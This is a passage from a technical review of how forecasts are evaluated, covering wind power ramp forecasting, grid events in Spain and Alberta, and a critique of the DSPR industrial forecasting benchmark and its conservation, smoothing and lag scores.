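If the forecast spreads the same fall evenly over two hours, centred on the right moment, it still has 45 of its 120 minutes to go when the wind finishes falling, fifteen minutes after that moment. The other plants are then 375 MW short. Fifteen minutes before the midpoint, there was a surplus of 375 MW. The surplus and the shortage each total 187.5 MWh, so the net energy error is zero.

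| Forecast | Peak shortage (MW) | Energy short (MWh) | Peak surplus (MW) | Energy surplus (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes late | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 minutes early | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Spread over two hours, fall in the middle | 375 | 187.5 | 375 | 187.5 |
| Spread over two hours, fall at the start | 750 | 750 | 0 | 0 |

Lag and smoothing require different reserves. Covering the late forecast's error takes 1,000 MW of extra supply and enough energy to sustain it. The smooth forecast's error takes much less power to cover, but in both directions. It swings from a 375 MW surplus to a 375 MW shortage in half an hour, or 25 MW a minute, almost as fast as the late forecast's 33 MW a minute. A battery suits this well because it can store the surplus and return most of it half an hour later. When wind rises instead of falling, the shortage comes first, so the battery must already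 be charged.

The last row of the table shows why 375 MW may not be enough. Forecasts are usually smooth because the timing of the ramp is uncertain, so the fall won't always come in the middle of the two hours. If it comes at the start, the peak shortage doubles to 750 MW.

*Evaluating the Prediction of Wind Power Ramping Events* (Meng, Smet and colleagues, 2025) reports that storms can change the output of Belgium's offshore wind farms by nearly half their capacity, about 1,100 MW, within 30 minutes.

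### Unforeseen falls in Spain and Alberta

On the evening of 22 July 2026, Spain's grid operator asked large industrial customers to disconnect for an hour and 42 minutes under a service that pays them to do so. It blamed an unforeseen fall in wind output, according to Libre Mercado's *Segundo apagón industrial en una semana por una caída eólica "no prevista"* (2026). The operator used about 943 MW of the service's 1,775 MW. It said it acted to maintain required reserves and that supply was never in danger. The forecast error cost money and interrupted factories, but did not lead to involuntary cuts.

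*Red Eléctrica frena la industria por novena vez* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that by late September the operator had used the service nine times in 2026, seven of them since mid-July. *Red Eléctrica exprime los cortes de luz a la industria* (Economía Digital, 2026) links the summer's increase to the imprecision of renewables. But *Red Eléctrica para a la industria por décima vez* (Roca, 2026) attributes the tenth use to low renewable output and unavailable gas plants, and that kind of shortage can occur even when the forecast is accurate.

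According to Red Eléctrica's *La subasta del Servicio de Respuesta Activa de la Demanda (SRAD)* (2026), the operator has since secured 2,068 MW of this reserve for the first half of 2027, up from 1,725 MW a year earlier but less than the 2,405 MW it sought.

An overestimate of wind contributed to Alberta's first load shedding since 2013. According to the market regulator's review, Alberta MSA's *Alberta electricity system events on January 13 and April 5, 2024* (2024), wind output fell from about 1,300 MW at midnight on 5 April to about 200 MW at around 9 a.m. The midnight forecast was about 400 MW too high, so it had anticipated roughly 700 MW of the 1,100 MW fall. The demand forecast was off by an average of only 41 MW that day.

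The main cause was planned and unplanned outages that removed about 4,000 MW of thermal generation. The operator declared an emergency at 06:49. S&P Global quotes the operator's vice president for grid reliability as saying that an expected cushion of 800 MW had disappeared because wind was lower than forecast and idle thermal plants were slow to start. At 08:48 a 395 MW gas unit tripped, and five minutes later the operator ordered distributors to cut 244 MW. It cancelled the order after 26 minutes. AESO's *Media Briefing* (2024), the operator's notice, confirms the generation shortfall and the brief rotating outages.

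An extra 400 MW of wind would probably have avoided the cuts. Whether a correct forecast would have avoided them is less clear, because someone also had to be able to act on it. Until about 06:00, less than three hours before the cuts, one of the operator's two public outlooks still showed adequate supply for that hour. One thermal unit that started that night took around 14 hours to come online and another four to become fully available. Even a forecast corrected six hours ahead would be too late for a plant like that.

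Alberta has since addressed this with a rule that lets the operator order slow plants to start when the expected supply cushion falls below 932 MW. Alberta MSA calculates that the expected cushion for the hour of the cuts had been below that level since midday on 3 April. Under the rule, the operator would therefore have ordered the start of a coal-to-gas unit that was idle for commercial reasons, and its full output would have made the cuts unnecessary. But the unit reported a fault later the same morning while preparing to start, so it might not have helped.

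A rule like this still depends on the forecast. If the forecast overestimates wind by 400 MW, a true cushion of 600 MW looks like 1,000 MW and the order is never given. It is unclear whether learned models produced the Spanish and Albertan forecasts, so these events show what can happen when a forecast misses a fall in wind, but not how often learned forecasters miss one.

### Learned forecasts for Belgian offshore wind

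Meng and colleagues tested whether machine learning improves ramp forecasts for 11 offshore wind farms with a combined capacity of 2,262 MW. They used 15-minute output records for 2022 and 2023, along with wind forecasts from Belgium's national weather service for up to 60 hours ahead.

The service's operational weather model overestimates output because it ignores wakes, the slower air behind each turbine. A newer version includes them. Meng and colleagues converted its wind forecasts into power using a power curve, a neural network and a set of boosted decision trees. The power curve is a physical formula in which power rises with the cube of wind speed. The two learned models took wind speed, wind direction and the forecast horizon as inputs. Meng and colleagues trained them on 2022 data to minimise absolute error and tested them on 2023 data.

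The learned models had a lower overall error, especially in the first two days, and cut the average bias from about −5 per cent of capacity to −1 per cent. They did not predict changes in output any better. The table gives the mean absolute error of the predicted change, as a percentage of capacity.

| Weather model and conversion | 15-minute change | One-hour change | One-hour change, up to 24 hours ahead | One-hour change, 24 to 48 hours ahead |
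|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wakes, power curve | 2.6 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Wakes, power curve | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Wakes, neural network | 2.4 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Wakes, boosted trees | 2.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 6.5 |

The learned models' one-hour errors were nearly the same as the power curve's, at 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points (2 to 5 MW) higher. Adding wakes to the weather model made a larger difference, about 14 MW.

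Part of the explanation is that removing a constant bias lowers the overall error without improving the ramps. The bias cancels when one value is subtracted from the next, so a forecast that is always 113 MW too low, or 5 per cent of capacity, still predicts every change correctly. The learned models also converted the wind forecast to power separately for each moment. If the weather model predicted a front an hour too late, they lacked the information to correct the timing.

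All the forecasts varied too little over cycles of two hours or less. The boosted trees kept more of this fast variation than the neural network, so Meng and colleagues used only the trees in their tests of individual ramps.

For those tests, Meng and colleagues removed days when the wind exceeded 20 metres per second, about 14 per cent of the total, because turbines may shut themselves down in storms. They also removed periods when operators had deliberately reduced output. Even so, output fell by at least half of capacity within an hour on 13 days in 2023, and by at least a tenth on 240 days.

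### Scoring ramps with tolerances

To score ramps individually, Meng and colleagues define a ramp as a change in output of at least a threshold $\theta$ over a fixed interval, such as 30 per cent of capacity in an hour. All their models scored very low on a strict test that compares forecast and observed ramps at each moment. With a 30 per cent threshold, this test would count a forecast fall of 29 per cent as a miss, as well as an otherwise perfect forecast that placed the ramp 15 minutes late.

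They therefore added two tolerances. With a time tolerance $\tau$, a forecast ramp matches an observed one if the two are no more than $\tau$ apart. With a power tolerance $\beta$, a forecast change of $(1-\beta)\theta$ is enough for a hit, and a false alarm requires at least $(1+\beta)\theta$. For a threshold of 30 per cent and a tolerance of 20 per cent, these limits are 24 and 36 per cent of capacity. The overall score is the critical success index,

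$$\text{CSI} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}.$$

With tolerances of one hour and 20 per cent, the boosted trees had a slightly higher CSI than either power-curve forecast at every threshold except falls of half the capacity, which were rare. Adding wakes to the power-curve forecast reduced false alarms but increased misses, as one would expect from a forecast that varies too little. Every model predicted small ramps better than large ones, and rises better than falls. This is unfortunate because dispatchers generally find a sudden shortage harder to handle than a surplus.

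The forecasts predicted nearly all large ramps that came with severe rain, but produced many misses and false alarms in light and moderate rain. A dispatcher could therefore hold more reserve when the forecast shows moderate rain than when it shows a severe storm front.

The tolerances can reverse the ranking that average error gives. In the 1,000 MW example, the late forecast has 3.6 times the squared error of the smooth one. If a ramp is defined as a fall of 800 MW within an hour, a forecast fall of 640 MW is enough under the same tolerances. The late forecast shows a fall of 1,000 MW half an hour after the real one, so it counts as a hit. The smooth forecast never falls by more than 500 MW in an hour, so it counts as a miss.

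Either ranking can be right, depending on how the dispatcher uses the forecast. A dispatcher who sees the late forecast the day before knows to keep fast plants ready that afternoon, while the smooth forecast gives much less warning. But a dispatcher who schedules plants minute by minute will be 1,000 MW short with the late forecast and 375 MW short with the smooth one. The time tolerance should therefore not exceed the timing error the operator can cover, and it could reasonably be shorter for late forecasts than for early ones.

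Long tolerances also inflate the score by matching one forecast ramp to several real ones. In March 2023, a real fall of 36.1 per cent was followed three and a half hours later by another of 35.6 per cent. No model predicted the first fall, but one forecast a fall of 35.4 per cent for two hours after the second. With a tolerance of five and a half hours, that single forecast would count as a hit for both.

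Meng and colleagues also propose a Ramp Alignment Score (RAS), which measures timing. They divide the forecast into windows of $T$ steps and note the first step in each window at which a ramp occurs, $t_{\text{obs}}$, and the first at which one is forecast, $t_{\text{pred}}$. Either is zero if there is no ramp. The score is

$$\text{RAS} = \frac{|t_{\text{pred}} - t_{\text{obs}}|}{T},$$

and lower is better. With three-hour windows, both forecasts that included wakes scored better than the operational one at most thresholds, but the boosted trees and the power curve were about equal.

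Because the score uses zero for "no ramp", it can penalize a missed ramp less than one forecast late. A three-hour window has 12 steps of 15 minutes. If a real ramp comes in step 1 and the forecast misses it, the score is 1/12. If the forecast catches the ramp but puts it in step 3, the score is 2/12, which is worse. A ramp missed in step 12 scores 1, so the penalty for a miss depends on where the window begins. Giving every miss and false alarm a score of 1 would correct this. The score also ignores the size of the ramp, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge.

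### From a forecast to an alert

Whether a dispatcher should prepare for a ramp depends on the ramp's probability and the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose keeping fast plants ready costs $30,000, and an uncovered ramp costs $600,000 in emergency measures. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a ramp exceeds 30,000/600,000, or 5 per cent. Using this threshold can be the cheapest policy even if most alerts are false.

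The CSI does not reflect this, because it counts a false alarm as heavily as a miss. Suppose a season has ten ramps. One forecaster catches eight and raises eight false alarms, for a CSI of 0.44. Another catches six and raises one false alarm, for a CSI of 0.55. If preparation prevents the whole loss, preparation and missed ramps cost $1.68 million with the first forecaster and $2.61 million with the second. This argument has a limit, because false alarms also erode operators' confidence, as Meng and colleagues note, and an alert does not prevent losses if operators ignore it.

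The dispatcher can estimate the probability for this decision from scenarios. If 8 of 100 scenarios contain a fall of 800 MW in the next two hours, the estimated chance is 8 per cent, which is above the 5 per cent threshold, and the dispatcher should prepare. The dispatcher can also use the scenarios to size the reserve, for example to cover the shortage in 95 of the 100. Both uses depend on the forecaster's uncertainty estimates being reliable during ramps. *Hybrid Semantic Context-Enhanced Ensemble Learning for Wind Power Ramp-Event Forecasting* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on turbine data in which prediction intervals that covered most cases well became less reliable during ramps. A reserve based on such intervals would be too small during a ramp.

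Another approach is to forecast the ramps themselves. Sengupta, Mishra and Shreya (2026) do this in *Agentic Workflow Using RBAθ for Event Prediction* because ramps typically make up fewer than 5 per cent of samples, which biases ordinary training towards steady conditions. Their models predict the start, size and duration of the next ramp, then reconstruct the power curve from those predictions. Random forests were more robust at this than survival analysis, a standard statistical method for predicting the time until an event.

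Sengupta and colleagues define a ramp by its slope, with a threshold that rises when recent output has been more variable. This helps identify unusual changes at different wind farms, but it is a poor basis for a dispatcher's alert because a 500 MW fall uses the same reserve in a gusty week as in a calm one. The dispatcher's threshold should be in megawatts and depend on the available reserve.

### When average error is the right target

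For some users, average error is enough to judge a forecast. A wind farm's owner typically sells power in advance and pays for any difference between the amount sold and the amount delivered. If every megawatt-hour of difference costs the same, in either direction and at any time, the total cost is proportional to the sum of the absolute errors. The forecast with the lowest mean absolute error then costs the owner the least, and a separate ramp score would add nothing. If the cost per megawatt-hour rises in proportion to the size of the error, squared error is the right measure.

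The argument changes if shortages and surpluses have different prices. If each missing megawatt-hour costs three times as much as each surplus megawatt-hour, the owner should offer the 25th percentile of the possible output and judge forecasters by how well they predict that percentile.

Prices can also rise during a ramp, because neighbouring wind farms fall short at the same time. On the morning of the Alberta cuts, the market price was about C$307 per megawatt-hour between 5 and 6 a.m. and C$1,000 from 7 to 11 a.m., so an error in the later hours was more than three times as expensive. An owner can account for this by weighting each error by the market price at the time.

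A grid operator also has to consider the added cost once the reserve runs out. Suppose forecaster A is always wrong by 60 MW, while forecaster B is wrong by 30 MW but also misses one 1,000 MW fall a month by 30 minutes. Over a 30-day month, A's errors add up to 43,200 MWh and B's to about 22,100 MWh. At $100 per megawatt-hour, A's errors cost $4.3 million and B's cost $2.2 million.

If the operator has 400 MW of reserve, B's missed ramp also leaves 180 MWh of demand unserved. B remains cheaper overall unless each unserved megawatt-hour costs more than about $11,700. So the forecaster with the lower average error can be the better choice even when the other never misses a ramp, provided the difference in everyday accuracy is large enough.

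If A's usual error were 35 MW instead of 60 MW, the break-even cost would fall to about $1,700 per megawatt-hour. Average error is therefore least useful for choosing between forecasters that are almost equally accurate, unless the reserve can cover the largest ramp either might miss.

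## Scores for the three faults, and a benchmark that uses them

Forecasters with almost the same average error can still predict quite different futures. Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, trained 19 types of neural network on 11 datasets and kept every model whose validation error was within 5 per cent of the best. For electricity demand in Queensland, 332 models qualified. In one case, 165 of them predicted that demand would peak that evening, and 167 predicted that it would peak the following morning.

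Albini and colleagues also found that the average gap between two forecasts barely indicates how much they disagree about timing, with rank correlations averaging between 0.10 and 0.27. They conclude that no single measure captures every kind of disagreement. A developer who wants to find broken balances, over-smoothing and lag therefore needs a separate score for each.

Zhang and Wang propose three such scores and use them to compare ten forecasters. The scores do not measure exactly what their names suggest.

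### Three scores on an eight-minute series

For broken balances, Zhang and Wang use Mean Conservation Accuracy (MCA). It compares the forecast's total over the horizon with the outcome's total, then averages over all $N$ test forecasts:

$$\text{MCA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{\left|\sum_{h}\hat y_{i,h}-\sum_{h} y_{i,h}\right|}{\sum_{h} y_{i,h}+\epsilon}\right)\times 100\%,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

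For over-smoothing, they use the Total Variation Ratio (TVR). It adds up the sizes of the forecast's moves from each reading to the next and compares the sum with the same sum for the outcome:

$$\text{TVR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-\left|1-\frac{\sum_{h}|\hat y_{i,h+1}-\hat y_{i,h}|}{\sum_{h}|y_{i,h+1}-y_{i,h}|+\epsilon}\right|\right]\times 100\%.$$

For lag, they use Trend Directional Accuracy (TDA). Let $\mathcal K$ be the intervals in which the outcome's average changes by more than a threshold $\delta$. TDA is the share of those intervals in which the forecast's average moves in the same direction:

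$$\text{TDA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal K|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal K}\mathbf 1\big[\operatorname{sgn}(\Delta\bar{\hat y}_k)=\operatorname{sgn}(\Delta\bar y_k)\big]\times 100\%.$$

Suppose outlet NOx is 20 mg/m³ for four minutes and 60 mg/m³ for the next four. The total over the eight minutes is 320, and the only change is a rise of 40. The table gives scores for five made-up forecasts of this step. The definition of TDA doesn't specify the threshold or the length of the intervals, so the TDA scores here are based on the average of the first four minutes and the average of the last four.

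| Forecast | Values (mg/m³) | Mean squared error | MCA (%) | TVR (%) | TDA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 40 throughout | 400 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope | 20, 25, 30, 35, 45, 50, 55, 60 | 87.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Jitter | 40, 35, 45, 35, 45, 40, 40, 40 | 362.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One minute late | 20 for five minutes, then 60 | 200 | 87.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 per cent high | 22 for four minutes, then 66 | 20 | 90 | 90 | 100 |

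The jittering forecast, which never shows the step, and the sloping forecast, which turns the step into a gradual rise, both get 100 per cent on all three scores. The forecast that runs 10 per cent high scores lower than either, although it has the step in the right minute and by far the smallest error.

### What the scores leave out

MCA measures bias, because it depends only on the total over the horizon. It also leaves out what enters the plant. For an SCR unit, it uses neither the inlet NOx nor the ammonia, so a score of 100 per cent doesn't show that a forecast accounts for all the material. If a faulty meter makes the recorded outcome break the mass balance, a forecast must break it too to score 100 per cent.

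Zhang and Wang cite *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019) as the source of MCA, but the measure in that paper is a true balance residual. Beucler and colleagues trained networks to reproduce convection in a climate model. They wrote four conservation laws, including those for energy and water, as linear equations in the network's inputs and outputs, and measured the average squared amount by which the predictions violated them.

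They also work out how the residual relates to accuracy. When every coefficient is 1, the squared residual equals the sum of the squared errors plus twice the product of each pair of errors. The splitter forecast discussed earlier had errors of 2 and 5 tonnes, so

$$7^2 = (2^2 + 5^2) + 2\times 2\times 5 = 29 + 20.$$

With errors of 5 and −5 tonnes, the squared errors add to 50, the product term is −50, and the residual is zero. A model can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other. In Beucler and colleagues' tests, a neural network trained only for accuracy could violate the conservation laws more than a linear regression did.

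TVR has a different problem. It can't separate noise from real plant behaviour. Suppose the true NOx is constant and the analyser adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 mg/m³. Successive readings then differ by 1.13 mg/m³ on average, which adds up to about 26 mg/m³ over a window of 24 readings. A flat forecast would be correct, but its TVR would be zero, and the forecaster could raise the score only by adding noise.

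TVR is also symmetric. A score of 65 per cent can mean that the forecast moves 35 per cent too little or 35 per cent too much, so a low score doesn't prove that the forecast is over-smoothed.

TDA does not measure the size of a move. If NOx rises by 40 mg/m³ and the forecast rises by 1, the forecast counts as correct. TDA also does not penalise lateness that leaves the direction within the interval unchanged, as in the table, or false alarms, because it counts only the intervals in which the outcome moved. Guessing up or down at random scores about 50 per cent, so a TDA of 75 per cent is halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

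### Ten forecasters on four datasets

The benchmark covers an SCR unit, a cement kiln, one wind turbine and the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers use for testing. The kiln data are readings taken every ten seconds for 35 days, and the target is carbon monoxide. The Tennessee Eastman target is reactor pressure, recorded every three minutes, and the turbine target is power output over 245 days. Zhang and Wang split each record in time order, with 60 per cent for training, 20 for validation and 20 for testing.

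Seven of the ten forecasters are published neural networks. The eighth is a second version of one of these, TimeMixer, that adds a soft penalty for violating conservation laws. The other two are DSPR, which is Zhang and Wang's own network, and a linear model of the kind that conventional MPC uses.

The table gives the mean absolute error in normalised units, where 1 is usually one standard deviation of the target. All other figures are percentages. For the last three datasets, each cell gives the error followed by TVR.

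| Forecaster | SCR error | SCR MCA | SCR TVR | SCR TDA | Kiln | Tennessee Eastman | Wind turbine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSPR | 0.265 | 99.8 | 97.2 | 83.5 | 0.291 / 96.8 | 0.437 / 91.7 | 0.335 / 83.2 |
| TimeMixer | 0.286 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 74.9 | 0.308 / 84.2 | 0.456 / 84.4 | 0.338 / 76.5 |
| TimeMixer with penalty | 0.292 | 99.5 | 82.0 | 76.5 | 0.312 / 80.5 | 0.461 / 82.1 | 0.402 / 78.5 |
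| PatchTST | 0.287 | 97.9 | 91.2 | 78.6 | 0.315 / 85.6 | 0.459 / 83.8 | 0.348 / 70.9 |
| TimeFilter | 0.297 | 98.4 | 86.5 | 73.0 | 0.318 / 82.5 | 0.481 / 81.5 | 0.343 / 76.3 |
| TimesNet | 0.297 | 98.5 | 65.4 | 68.5 | 0.338 / 90.5 | 0.473 / 70.9 | 0.391 / 56.6 |
| MSGNet | 0.302 | 98.2 | 85.2 | 71.5 | 0.322 / 82.0 | 0.477 / 69.6 | 0.388 / 53.3 |
| iTransformer | 0.307 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 72.5 | 0.327 / 81.5 | 0.504 / 76.6 | 0.354 / 58.5 |
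| Informer | 0.448 | 96.5 | 55.4 | 62.0 | 0.468 / 58.2 | 0.655 / 62.5 | 0.602 / 45.6 |
| Linear model | 0.675 | 95.0 | 48.5 | 55.0 | 0.585 / 52.0 | 0.720 / 55.0 | 0.778 / 42.0 |

TimeFilter and TimesNet are the best evidence here that models with the same average error can differ in variation. On the SCR data, both have an error of 0.297, but TVR is 86.5 per cent for TimeFilter and 65.4 per cent for TimesNet. On the kiln data, TimesNet has the third-highest error of the ten and the second-highest TVR.

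DSPR has the lowest error and the highest TVR on every dataset. Its average error is lower than TimeMixer's by 7 per cent on the SCR data, 6 per cent on the kiln, 4 per cent on Tennessee Eastman and 1 per cent on the turbine. Zhang and Wang trained both networks three times, and on the turbine the difference of 0.003 is smaller than the standard deviation between TimeMixer's runs, which is 0.005.

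They conclude from the penalised version of TimeMixer that soft penalties force a model to smooth its forecasts. The penalty lowered TVR on three of the four datasets but raised it from 76.5 to 78.5 per cent on the turbine. It also raised MCA and TDA on all four. Average error rose substantially only on the turbine. It rose by 0.006 on the SCR data and 0.004 on the kiln data, where the unpenalised TimeMixer's error varied between runs by 0.003 and 0.004 respectively.

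The results also cover only one penalty at one weight, and Zhang and Wang don't report the weight or the conservation equations. It isn't obvious what conservation equation would apply to a single turbine, because its power depends on the wind passing through its blades, which no instrument fully measures. The results are therefore weak evidence against soft penalties in general.

### How DSPR works

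DSPR adds a correction to a base forecast from TimeMixer. A second network calculates the correction from the relationships among the plant's variables, and a learned factor between 0 and 1 scales it.

The adaptive window sets how far back part of the second network looks at each variable. Its length, in readings, is

$$\tau = 1 + (\tau_{\max}-1)\,\sigma(\mathbf h\cdot\mathbf w),$$

where $\mathbf h$ summarises the variable's current state, $\mathbf w$ holds learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. That part of the network ignores readings older than $\tau$. The idea is that the window should shorten when the gas moves faster and effects follow their causes sooner.

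The prior graph is a table of ones and zeros that marks which variables may directly influence which others. The network blends this table with links it learns from the data, and an extra term in the training loss penalizes contradictions of links that engineers have confirmed. Neither the graph nor the window contains a mass balance, so nothing in DSPR forces its forecasts to conserve material.

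Zhang and Wang removed parts of the model one at a time and tested each version on the kiln data.

| Version | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Full DSPR | 0.291 |
| No adaptive window | 0.306 |
| Base forecast only | 0.308 |
| Prior graph with its links shuffled | 0.328 |
| No prior graph | 0.332 |

Adding the correction to three other networks also cut the error, by 4.1 per cent for PatchTST, 5.2 per cent for iTransformer and 5.9 per cent for TimesNet. A similar gain with four different base forecasters is fairly good evidence that the correction makes kiln forecasts more accurate.

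It is less clear why the correction helps. Without the prior graph, the model did 8 per cent worse than the base forecast alone, although it could in principle have turned the correction off. The second network therefore seems to overfit easily, and the graph may help mainly by limiting what that network can learn. Removing the adaptive window also eliminated most of the benefit, although the plant changes slowly.

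These tests report only average errors, so they don't show which part of DSPR raised TVR on the kiln from 84.2 to 96.8 per cent. That rise matters more to the claim of physical realism than the gain in accuracy does.

### Whether DSPR learned the transport delay

Zhang and Wang say that the adaptive window recovers transport delays in the SCR unit without being given them. The learned delays range from about 105 to 115 seconds across three groups of test data, and they attribute the 10-second difference to gas moving through a 15-metre reactor at 8 to 12 metres per second. But at those speeds, gas crosses the reactor in under two seconds, so changes in gas speed could alter the delay by only about 0.6 seconds.

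The formula suggests another explanation. The window can reach at most 20 readings, and if the learned weights are all near zero, as they often are when training starts, $\sigma$ is about 0.5. The window is then

$$1 + 19\times 0.5 = 10.5 \text{ readings},$$

or 105 seconds at one reading every ten seconds. The reported delays may therefore be little more than the starting value.

The weights may also have been hard to train. The paper defines the window with an abrupt edge, so a tiny change in $\tau$ normally leaves the same readings inside it and doesn't change the forecast. Training by small adjustments then gives no indication of whether to lengthen or shorten the window. However, the code may use a smoother edge.

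Even a well-trained window would not measure a delay directly, because a 110-second window includes a cause that acted 40 seconds ago as well as one that acted 110 seconds ago. The paper contrasts DSPR's delays with those of the penalised TimeMixer, which, as the paper describes it, has no adaptive window.

A convincing test would use data with known delays. *Delay-Guided Attention for Quality Prediction in Multistage Manufacturing* (2026) scores its learned delays this way, reporting the average error where a true delay exists and the average predicted delay where the true delay is zero. Since the Tennessee Eastman plant is a simulation, Zhang and Wang could have added a known delay to one of its inputs and checked whether DSPR found it.

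The learned graph has similar problems. For the wind turbine, Zhang and Wang report a link of 0.63 from wind speed to power and 0.82 from power to wind speed. The strongest link, close to 1, runs from the direction the turbine faces to the wind direction, although a turbine turns to follow the wind. The network calculates a similarity score between two variables' internal representations, which is the same in both directions, and then scales each variable's links to add up to 1. The two directions differ only because of this scaling, so a link's direction is not evidence of cause and effect.

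Retraining the model or using a different part of the record left the five strongest links much the same, with an average overlap score of 0.87 out of 1. The links are therefore stable, but they are correlations and could still have cause and effect reversed.

### Problems with the comparison

The SCR and kiln data belong to East Hope Group, an industrial company where Zhang works, so nobody outside the company can check those results. Outsiders can check only the results for the simulated chemical plant and the single turbine, where DSPR's gains in average error are smallest.

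The normalised units make it hard to judge whether any of the gains matter. *BITS* (2026), a benchmark for irregularly timed data, warns that normalising can make errors look small and hide their practical meaning, and it also reports results in original units. If outlet NOx at the SCR unit had a standard deviation of 5 mg/m³, as in Liu and colleagues' simulation, DSPR's advantage over TimeMixer would be about 0.1 mg/m³.

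Normalising also breaks MCA. Normalised values average about zero, so a window's total can be close to zero or negative. If the outcome's total is −2 and the forecast's is 2, the formula gives 1 − 4/(−2) = 3, or 300 per cent, for a forecast with the wrong sign.

Using the original units causes a similar problem on the turbine. Zhang and Wang set negative power readings to zero, so the total for a calm period can be exactly zero. Any forecast above zero would get an enormous negative score, and a few such periods would dominate the average. The paper nevertheless reports MCA between 92.5 and 99.2 per cent. These figures would make sense if Zhang and Wang had summed the whole test period before dividing, but MCA would then measure only the forecaster's overall bias.

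DSPR's TVR of 97.2 per cent on the SCR data is also surprisingly high. If the readings were pure noise and the forecast contained the same amount of noise with different random values, their total variations would still differ by chance, and TVR would average about 86 per cent over the benchmark's horizons of 24 to 192 readings. For TVR to reach 97.2 per cent, either nearly all the variation in the SCR data must be predictable, which is hard to reconcile with DSPR's own errors, or the researchers calculated the score differently from the published formula.

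The baselines don't include the simplest forecast, which repeats the last reading. The linear model is a poor substitute, with a root-mean-square error of 1.05 on the SCR data and 1.09 on the turbine data. Always predicting the average would score about 1 if the test period varied as much as the training period. A linear model that uses past readings should normally do better, so this one was probably badly fitted.

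The evidence that the model adapts to operating regimes comes from a separate SCR test with a four-minute history and horizon. Zhang and Wang divided the test data into thirds by how much the target varied, and labelled them high, medium and low load. But a boiler running steadily at full load would fall into the "low load" group.

DSPR's error was 16 per cent lower than TimeMixer's in the most variable third, 6 per cent lower in the middle third and 7 per cent lower in the calmest, although the text gives 16 to 19 per cent for the first two. The gain during variable periods is useful because control is hardest then, but it is not evidence that the model adapts to load or gas speed.

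### Dividing the balance residual by sensor uncertainty

A better score for broken balances would use every stream in the balance and allow for the precision of the meters. For a balance $\sum_i a_i y_i = b$ whose meters have independent errors with standard deviations $\sigma_i$, it is

$$z = \frac{\sum_i a_i\hat y_i - b}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2\sigma_i^2}}.$$

The earlier SCR forecast has a residual of −7 moles and a combined meter uncertainty of 3.8 moles, so its $z$ is −1.8. As with the plain residual, the engineer should average $z$ over many forecasts and compare the result with the average $z$ for the plant's own readings.

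*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) compares learned weather models with reference data that have small imbalances of their own. In one test of the balance between gravity and pressure in the air, the learned models satisfied it better after ten days than the reference data did. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute this to smoothing, which removes the natural departures from balance. A very small residual can therefore be a sign of over-smoothing.

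The choice of reference data can also change the ranking. A conventional weather model scored worse than two of its learned competitors on one test, but did better than the learned models when Kasteleyn and colleagues judged it against the analysis it had started from. In a plant, an engineer can check for this by repeating the calculation with a second, independent meter, if there is one.

Like any balance check, $z$ misses values that are all late by the same amount, and an engineer can't calculate $z$ from outlet NOx alone.

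### Measuring lag at events

To measure lag, an engineer can shift the forecast in time and find the shift at which it best matches the outcome:

$$\hat\tau = \arg\max_{\tau}\ \operatorname{corr}\big(\hat y_{t+\tau},\, y_t\big).$$

A positive $\hat\tau$ means the forecast is late. Albini and colleagues use the same calculation to compare the timing of two forecasts. For a plant, the engineer should join all the forecasts made a fixed time ahead into one series and calculate the shift separately around each load change, because steady operation would otherwise dominate the result. If forecasts made four minutes ahead match the measurements best after a shift of four minutes, the model is probably repeating the last reading.

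Other scores can miss such shifts. *TopoCast* (2026) compared models on exchange-rate data and found that the FEDformer network had the largest displacement in time, although its squared error was competitive.

Correlation ignores scale, so a forecast rise of 1 mg/m³ at the right moment gets the same lag as a rise of 40 mg/m³. A flat forecast's lag can't be calculated, because its correlation is undefined. If the signal oscillates with a three-minute period, a forecast that is two and a half minutes late looks the same as one that is half a minute early. The range of shifts should therefore be shorter than half the period of any strong oscillation.

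### Measuring amplitude by frequency

TVR combines fast and slow movements, and the fast ones usually dominate. Suppose outlet NOx has a slow swing with an amplitude of 10 mg/m³ and a period of an hour, plus a ripple with an amplitude of 2 mg/m³ and a period of three minutes. Over an hour, the slow swing's rises and falls add up to 40 mg/m³ and the ripple's to 160 mg/m³. A forecast with only the ripple has a TVR of about 98 per cent, and one with only the slow swing has about 25 per cent.

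The remedy is to split both series into frequency bands and compare the power in each:

$$R_b = \frac{\text{power of the forecast in band } b}{\text{power of the outcome in band } b}.$$

Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so a ratio of 0.25 means the forecast has half the real amplitude. In the example, the forecast with only the ripple has a ratio of 0 in the slow band and 1 in the fast band, which makes the missing swing obvious.

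Kasteleyn and colleagues calculate this ratio for winds at different spatial scales. For GraphCast, the wavelength at which the ratio falls below one half rises from 320 km after 12 hours to 1,127 km after ten days. After ten days, another learned model, FuXi, had lost more than half the energy at wavelengths of around 3,100 km but had too much at the finest scales, possibly because of artificial noise. A single total could hide both faults, because the surplus partly offsets the loss.

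The ratio should sometimes be below 1, because even an ideal squared-error forecast varies less than the outcome. A low ratio is a fault only if the inputs could have predicted the missing movement or if the user needs realistic scenarios.

The ratio also ignores timing, so a forecast with the right oscillations at the wrong moments gets a perfect score. Measuring the correlation within each band helps detect this. A rare pulse is harder to assess because its power spreads over many bands and long periods of ordinary operation can obscure it.

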